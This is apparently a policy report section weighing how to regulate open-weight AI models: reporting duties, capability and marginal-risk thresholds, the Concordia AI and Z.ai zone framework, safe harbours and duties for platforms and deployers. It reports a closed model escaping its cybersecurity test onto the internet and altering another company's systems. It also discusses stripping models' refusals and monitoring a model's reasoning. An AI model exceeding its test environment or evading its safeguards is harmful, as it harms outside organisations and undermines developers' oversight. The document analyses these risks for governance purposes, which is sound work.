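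Even this rough method can't be used for open-weight models, because no single company has a log of what people do with downloaded copies. If a downloaded model broke into a company, the victim might record it as an ordinary hack. The small number of publicly known escapes by open-weight models is therefore very weak evidence that they are safer.

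## Arguments over who should document and who should check

When someone downloads a model, removes its refusals and uses it to attack a company, any duty to report under the EU's AI Act falls on the original developer, who probably knows least about what happened. Lawmakers who want to improve on this have four main options: treat open-weight and closed developers alike, ask less of open-weight developers, ask more of open-weight developers before release, or scale every developer's duties to the danger its model poses.

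Much of the disagreement comes from treating two kinds of duty as one. Any developer can keep records of its tests and show them to an inspector, but only a developer that keeps its weights private can monitor users and close their accounts.

### Equal duties

MacCarthy (2026) argues in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that companies should have to reduce a model's foreseeable risks whether or not they release its weights. MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, objects to the White House's voluntary reviews, which reportedly leave out open-weight models.

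His best example comes from Meta. During a cybersecurity test, the company's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet through a testing firm's misconfiguration and altered another company's internal systems. Meta disclosed this on 5 August 2026, almost four weeks after it had opened the model to the public. It plans to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. Meta has as much reason to test the new version for this behaviour as it had with the old one, and if anything more, because it won't be able to withdraw the weights.

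Opponents reply that testing an open-weight model's safeguards is pointless because anyone can remove them within minutes. MacCarthy himself reports that Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI asked a Chinese open-weight model with its guardrails removed how to make poliovirus, and got an answer. But he points out that customers can also remove closed models' safeguards by fine-tuning, and that people can use distillation to copy a closed model's abilities into a new model.

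This is only partly convincing, since the operator of a closed model can notice such attempts and cut the customer off. A better reply is that the law could give every developer the same duty, to test its model in the form attackers could realistically use. A closed developer would then test the model behind its filters, and an open-weight developer would test a copy with the refusals removed.

MacCarthy also wants the government to ban models that fail their assessments. The AI reporter Tony Peng objects that published weights spread around the world in minutes, so a ban would stop only law-abiding users. MacCarthy answers that people would still need a platform such as Hugging Face to get the weights, or servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft to run them, and that all of these companies are subject to US law. His answer is more persuasive for large models than for small ones, which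 many people can run on their own computers. Llama 3.1 405B needs eleven H100 chips at full precision, and few people own that many.

### Lighter duties

The European Union excuses many open-source developers from some documentation requirements, on the premise that publishing a model makes it transparent. The same idea appears in Microsoft's July open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The first 25 signatories included Nvidia, Meta, IBM, Mistral and Hugging Face. Google and OpenAI joined within days, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). By 3 August the letter had more than 270 signatories, but Anthropic had not signed.

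The signatories accept that "open weights carry real and distinct risks". They argue that closed models "can be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect", while a broad community can examine an open-weight model, find its flaws and build safeguards. They add that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use.

The letter is often more relevant to bans than to documentation. Its signatories ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models", but they don't ask to be exempted from documenting how they test models, so the 270 signatures aren't evidence of support for such an exemption. There were also fewer independent supporters than signatures. Huxiu's *通篇不提中国AI的公开信* (2026) notes that the lobbying group American Innovators Network signed alongside the two investment firms that led its founding, Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator.

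The same article objects to the letter's comparison with open-source software. Nobody can read a model's billions of numbers line by line, as a programmer can read source code. So the signatories have in effect argued that open-weight models are safer because people can test them, not because people can understand them. Testing can't recover the developer's own records, as the tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-R1 showed.

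Supporters of lighter duties can accept this and ask for a narrower exemption. A regulator who can download a model has little need for a document describing its architecture and size, so the law could stop requiring that document but still require developers to hand over test records.

In *Supporting Openness & Safety*, Slater (2026) argues that each party's duties should match what it knows and controls. He favours openness but doesn't think open projects should escape regulation, and he opposes broad duties to police what others do with a release. Under this principle, an open-weight developer would have to report its own test results but not monitor strangers' computers.

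Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns that rules penalising open weights would favour closed systems at home and let other countries lead in open models. That is a good reason not to give open-weight developers duties they can't meet, but a much weaker reason to excuse them from duties they can meet as easily as their closed competitors.

### Heavier duties before release

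A government can still cut off access to a closed model after its release. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that Anthropic disabled both models for all its customers because it couldn't verify every user's nationality in real time. If people had already downloaded the weights, the order would not have stopped their copies from running.

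Advocates of heavier duties want open-weight developers to do more before release. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) argues for this on the grounds that publishing weights is irreversible, so a developer can't make up afterwards for what it failed to do beforehand.

Current practice falls well short of what these advocates want. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviews how developers evaluated 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. It sets four criteria for evaluations suited to open weights. One family met all four, and most met none.

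The Swiss project behind *Apertus 1.5* shows that a developer outside the big companies can do this work. Its team tested release candidates for malicious uses such as weapons and disinformation, both as built and with refusals removed. It also gave three outside evaluators early access. Orange Cyberdefense Switzerland tested the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, the defence ministry's Cyber-Defence Campus assessed its overall risk, and the government's Spiez laboratory tested its knowledge of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The project's safety lead then recommended whether to release it. A volunteer group would find this harder to copy if its country had no such laboratories, or if they did not respond to its requests.

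Opponents object that heavier duties on open-weight developers would burden those whose models add least to what is already available. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on Epoch AI's index of general capability. By the time a developer publishes weights, people have usually had access to a more capable closed model for some time.

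OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025 illustrate the dispute. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on practical biology knowledge and troubleshooting, and open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well. Supporters of heavier duties can point out that open-weight models had nearly caught up with closed ones in a dangerous field, while opponents can respond that one more release changed little because two rivals had already published comparable models.

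The advocates have a good answer to the point about closed models, since filters and account bans keep most attackers from using them fully. They have no such answer about the open-weight rivals, because withholding a model achieves very little if it is no better than what anyone can already download. This is a reason to make duties depend on the model.

### Duties that rise with capability or marginal risk

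Judging each release by the risk it adds has broad support. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found a "high-level consensus" that the risks of openness should be compared with those of existing alternatives, including closed models and other technologies.

In a report for the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, Özcan and colleagues propose that developers open a model in proportion to how well they have demonstrated its safety. Most models would stay free to download. If a model exceeded a risk threshold but had clear scientific value, developers would share it only with vetted researchers, much as UK Biobank shares medical data, or let researchers use it in a closed environment without receiving the weights. The think tank accepts that some future models may be too dangerous to open at all.

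It recommends that government AI safety institutes set the thresholds and testing methods, with help from specialists in fields such as chemical weapons. It also explains why each company shouldn't set its own. In 2025 Anthropic flagged its closed model Claude Opus 4 as a possible weapons risk, while DeepSeek published an updated R1 that scored higher on general benchmarks. The example shows that one company's caution achieves little if a competitor applies a looser standard, though it doesn't prove that R1 was the more dangerous model, because general benchmarks don't measure weapons risk.

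OpenAI wants developers' duties to depend on how capable their models are. Lehane (2026), the company's chief global affairs officer, asks Congress in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* for mandatory rules covering "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" with the most capable models. He would exempt start-ups, small developers and researchers far from the frontier, and does not want safety rules to become "open-weights policy by another name".

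Rules based on capability and rules based on marginal risk can impose different duties on the same model. Under a capability rule, gpt-oss-120b might have faced strict duties because a fine-tuned copy did very well on written biology questions. A marginal-risk rule would have required less because a similar model was already available. But a rule based only on marginal risk would allow a long series of small increases in capability, such as the rise in open-weight models' hacking scores in 2026. A sensible rule would require every developer to run the full tests above a set capability level and use a marginal-risk comparison to help decide what to do about the results.

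Measurement is the hard part, a problem the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) raised in comments on a proposed framework for governing frontier AI. The proposal tied evaluations, whistleblower protection and liability to "severe risk" without defining the term. There are no agreed methods for measuring loss of control, self-improvement or even weapons-related abilities, and the proposal would have CAISI, the US testing body, develop them later with the companies it measures.

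Experts can disagree even within one field. Özcan and colleagues compare two American reports on AI and biological weapons, one by the National Academies and one by RAND. Both concluded that the AI of the time still needed a user with considerable expertise. But the National Academies looked mainly at specialised design tools and RAND mainly at language models, and RAND's report was much more urgent in tone. A threshold based on one report could miss the danger described in the other.

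Supporters of tiers can reply that a rough threshold is better than none. Testers can already rank models on cyberattacks fairly consistently, so lawmakers could begin there.

The tiers may also serve some developers' interests more than others'. Stanciuc (2026) observes in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* that a company that asks for regulation usually wants a particular kind. OpenAI already has testing and monitoring teams, so its list of requirements would cost it less than it would cost a newcomer. Lehane's exemption for small developers addresses much of this concern, though it would not help a newcomer that reached the frontier.

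### The framework by Concordia AI and Z.ai

In November 2026, Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.ai, the open-weight developer behind GLM-5.3, published their own version of tiered duties in a framework for open-weight models near the frontier. Three of the framework's eight named contributors work at Z.ai.

Tse and colleagues judge a release by four factors:

- **Deployment environment:** where people run the model, for what purpose, and with what oversight.
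- **Threat source:** who or what could cause harm, from criminals to careless engineers to the model itself.
- **Enabling capability:** what the model can do that makes a particular harm possible.
- **Societal resilience:** how well society can withstand the harm and recover from it.

The first three factors determine how much danger a release creates, and resilience determines how much of it society can absorb. A model crosses the threshold when the danger exceeds that amount, though the framework gives no formula for this.

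Publishing the weights makes each of the first three factors worse. Nobody controls where the model runs, and anyone can use it, from ordinary users with jailbreaks they found online to organisations with as much computing power as the developer. A professional team can strip the refusals once and upload the result for everyone else. The developer also has to consider the most that a well-equipped team could get the model to do by fine-tuning it, not just how the released version behaves.

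A hypothetical example shows why the capability threshold is lower for open-weight models. A developer might accept a score of up to 60 on a hacking test for a closed model, relying on filters and account bans to stop most misuse. If it published the weights, it would lose those protections and attackers could train the model further, so it might accept a score of only up to 40. Under these limits, the developer could sell access to a model that scored 50 but could not publish its weights.

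Tse and colleagues allow for thresholds to rise over time as resilience grows, since defenders also get the weights and can use them to find security holes or build their own safeguards. However, they measure resilience by "the receiving society", and a downloadable model can reach many societies at once. A country with good cybersecurity and strict checks on DNA orders may be ready for a model when its neighbour isn't, but both get it on the same day. A cautious developer would have to consider the least prepared places where its model could do serious harm.

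The developer then puts the model in one of three zones.

| Zone | Level of risk | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even for copies that others have modified maliciously | Publishes the weights, documents the model and watches for problems through feedback channels |
| Yellow | Tolerable only if the developer and hosting platforms take further measures | Releases in stages, restricts access to vetted users, or offers the model through an API while it evaluates a weight release |
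| Red | Over a "red line", for example in biological or cyber risk | Suspends or postpones the release |

If a developer discovers only after release that a model belongs in the red zone, all it can do is help others limit the damage.

The yellow zone's restrictions work only until the weights become public, so a yellow model should stay restricted until new evidence moves it to green. Tse and colleagues present GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release but don't assign it to a zone, though doing so would have been the most useful way to show how the scheme works.

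They want developers to publish detailed model cards, technical reports and evaluation data with the weights. If a model reasons at length before it answers, the card should disclose this, whether the developer's safety monitoring covers all of that reasoning or only the final answer, and what risk remains. They also want developers to give auditors full access before release and to repeat the affected tests after any material change to the training data, the training methods, the model's tools or the way they release it. By that standard, moving a model from an API to a public download is a reason to test again.

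Z.ai conceded something when it helped write that open-weight models, like its own, should face a lower capability threshold than closed models. But it also helped write a scheme that leaves the final judgement with the developer.

The framework leaves out loss of control on the grounds that no substantial evidence shows open release makes it worse. That exclusion looks premature, because a company can at least shut down a closed model that escapes from a test, whereas nobody can shut down every copy of a published one.

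### Safe harbours

A safe harbour protects people from legal liability if they meet certain conditions. It rewards developers for submitting to checks, whereas other rules rely on the threat of fines.

*An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, an October 2026 Manhattan Institute brief by Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer, proposes a trade with leading American AI companies. The companies would get the protection from antitrust law that they want in order to cooperate against security threats, including the theft of their models. In return, they would commit to releasing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each one passes an independent risk evaluation. Businesses could then plan around American models and depend less on Chinese ones.

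The danger in this plan is the schedule, because a company that had promised to release weights by a certain date would want the evaluation to go well, as would everyone waiting for the model. The plan would be safer if companies released the weights of older models that customers had already used as closed services for some time, since the developer would have a record of how people tried to misuse them. Even then, the evaluator would need to be free to reject a release without the company losing its antitrust protection.

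Other safe harbours would protect developers from lawsuits over harm. A 2025 version of California's SB 813 would have let private organisations certify developers, who could then have used the certificate as a defence in suits over injury or property damage, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The defence would have failed only if the harm resulted from intentional misconduct. The governor approved the bill on 9 September 2026, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, describes the law as a voluntary framework for independent organisations that assess AI models, starting in January 2027.

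Supporters of such a defence argue that it gives small companies a reason to pay for an assessment that no law requires. One objection is that a careless developer could use its certificate to escape liability. Even OpenAI's blueprint for federal regulation includes the line "No blanket safe harbors", according to the summary in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*.

Open weights add a further problem, because the certificate describes only the model the assessor tested, not the derivatives others make from it. A workable safe harbour would cover the tested version and whatever tampering the assessor had tried, and would lapse if the developer had withheld evidence.

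Outside testers also need protection, such as developers' promise under the EU's Code of Practice not to sue evaluators who test in good faith. Such protection matters mostly for closed models, because their terms of service can forbid this testing.

### Dividing duties among four parties

All four positions focus on the original developer, but other parties usually handle an open-weight model too. A downstream modifier trains it further, a hosting platform distributes it, and a deployer runs it for customers. Tse and colleagues think each of these parties needs its own governance, because the developer's controls don't carry over to whoever receives the weights. They leave open who is responsible when somebody modifies a model for harmful purposes.

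Slater's test of knowledge and control is a good starting point for dividing the work. A regulator also has to be able to enforce a duty against whoever owes it.

| Party | What it knows | What it can do | Whether a regulator can reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training data, test records, the model's worst-case ability before release | Change, delay or withhold the model before release; very little afterwards | Usually at home, often not abroad |
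| Downstream modifier | Which model it started from, what it added and why | Retest the model, repair its safeguards, label the derivative | Companies yes, anonymous uploaders rarely |
| Hosting platform | The uploader's account, the stated parent model, download numbers | Require labels, restrict or remove files | Usually, because the main platforms are established companies |
| Deployer | Customers, questions, answers and incidents | Add filters, close accounts, stop the service | Usually, wherever it has customers and assets |

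Large platforms seem a good place to put duties because there are few of them and regulators know where to find them. Tse and colleagues expect identity checks and usage monitoring to move to platforms and deployers, because the developer no longer controls who gets access. But Casper and colleagues report that platforms such as Hugging Face already struggle to find and remove models that break the platforms' rules. Even a one-minute check of each model, too short to discover what it can do, would take one employee about 20 working years across Hugging Face's roughly 2.1 million public repositories.

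Platforms can automate simpler checks. Özcan and colleagues note that Hugging Face has connected its site to Guardian, a commercial scanner that has identified security flaws in thousands of models. Guardian checks for flaws such as hidden backdoors, but not for knowledge of virology. A platform can't reasonably vouch for the safety of everything it hosts, but it can reasonably be told to require a stated parent model and licence for every upload, to remove a model promptly after a credible warning, and to keep account records.

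Strict duties could drive some uploaders to less careful sites. MacCarthy would accept that risk because ordinary companies would be reluctant to use those sites.

### A model that others modify and sell

The developer of an open-weight model might write in its model card that "the model refuses requests for help with dangerous biology". A start-up could then download the model, fine-tune it on 50 million tokens of veterinary records and upload the derivative to a hosting platform under a new name. A second company could run the derivative on rented servers and sell it as an advice service to farmers who have never heard of the original model.

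The original developer can't know about any of this, so its duties should come before the release. It should test a copy with the refusals removed, then publish the result and the hash of the weights it tested. It could also release a set of questions that others can use to check the refusals.

The start-up knows exactly what it changed. Ordinary fine-tuning can weaken refusals by accident, so the start-up should test both the original model and its derivative on those questions. If the refusal rate drops from 98 per cent to 70 per cent, its model card should give both figures. The card should also name the parent model, give its hash and describe the new training data. The EU doesn't normally require any of this, because training on 50 million tokens uses far less than a third of the original training compute. That threshold makes sense for a provider's full set of duties, but it doesn't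 allow for a much shorter set that would suit a small modifier.

The platform should refuse the upload if the start-up leaves the parent model blank. If the start-up names the wrong parent, a provenance test on the weights could expose the mistake without anyone's cooperation.

Only the company selling the service sees what the farmers ask. It should check that it is running the file the start-up tested, add its own filter for dangerous biology and keep logs. It is also the only party that can report an incident promptly. Lehane proposes that AI companies give prompt written notice to any organisation whose protected systems their models break into during development or testing. Lawmakers could extend that duty to anyone who runs a model as a service, which would close part of the gap in the AI Act.

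If a customer used the service to plan an attack, an investigator would begin with the seller, whose name is on the invoice. The seller's logs would show what the model answered, and the hash would identify the derivative. The platform's records would lead to the start-up, and the start-up's model card would identify the original developer. Each step depends on a record that takes very little effort to keep. Without the hash, the seller and the start-up could each blame the other for the missing refusals.

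Someone who modifies a model maliciously would keep no such records. They could remove its refusals and upload the result from an anonymous account, and the platform could only delete it. A regulator could still forbid companies to sell services based on models of unknown origin, but it could do nothing about a person who ran the model at home.

For that person, the only two protections left are whatever the original developer did before release, such as filtering dangerous biology out of the training data, and checks outside AI, such as screening by companies that make synthetic DNA. OpenAI has endorsed California's AB 1864, which would require those companies to follow federal screening standards. Such checks work the same way whichever model gave the advice.

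### What compliance costs small and volunteer developers

Small developers warn that safety rules will drive them out, and the experience of other open projects suggests they can be right. Slater gives the example of California's Digital Age Assurance Act, a 2025 law that required operating system providers to ask for a user's age at account setup and pass an age range on to apps. Apple and Microsoft can do that, but volunteers maintain some versions of the free operating system Linux, and some of these versions have no central accounts.

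Open-source organisations, developers and users told legislators that the burden could force smaller projects to stop serving people in the state. The legislators then exempted anyone who distributes an operating system or application under a licence that lets recipients copy, redistribute and modify it. Colorado adopted a similar rule.

This testimony comes from people who wanted an exemption, concerns age checks rather than AI, and does not estimate the cost of compliance. But it describes how some duties would force a project to become a different kind of organisation, a burden that a count of staff hours would miss. A duty to monitor users would do that to a volunteer who shares a fine-tuned model, whereas naming the parent model would take the volunteer a minute.

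Known prices for AI evaluations vary widely. Even the most limited audit proposed in *Frontier AI Auditing* would take 30 to 60 per cent of the budget of a project that spends $1 million on a model, and a volunteer with no budget couldn't pay for it. By contrast, ten attempts by GLM-5.2 on the UK AI Security Institute's simulated company network would cost about $460. That figure excludes the cost of the staff who built the network and interpreted the results, which is much of the real expense.

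Small developers would therefore gain most from tests that others have already built. The July letter calls for governments to invest in shared evaluation frameworks and in computing power for start-ups and researchers. With a public set of tests, instructions, and a free service to run them on small models, a small developer could do in an afternoon what would otherwise be a research project.

Regulators also need to know which tests reveal enough to justify their burden. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) asks evaluation designers to record how burdensome each test is and how much it reveals. EU law's principle of proportionality favours the less burdensome of two equally informative tests, but a regulator can't apply it without that information.

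A capability threshold would exempt most small developers, because training a model near the frontier costs far more than an audit. The exception is a small group that fine-tunes someone else's very capable model, which can produce a near-frontier derivative for a few hundred dollars. Requiring a full audit would stop such a group from publishing, but it could still name the parent model, describe its data and rerun a free test. If the test showed a large increase in a dangerous ability, the group could withhold the weights and ask a government institute to examine the model further.
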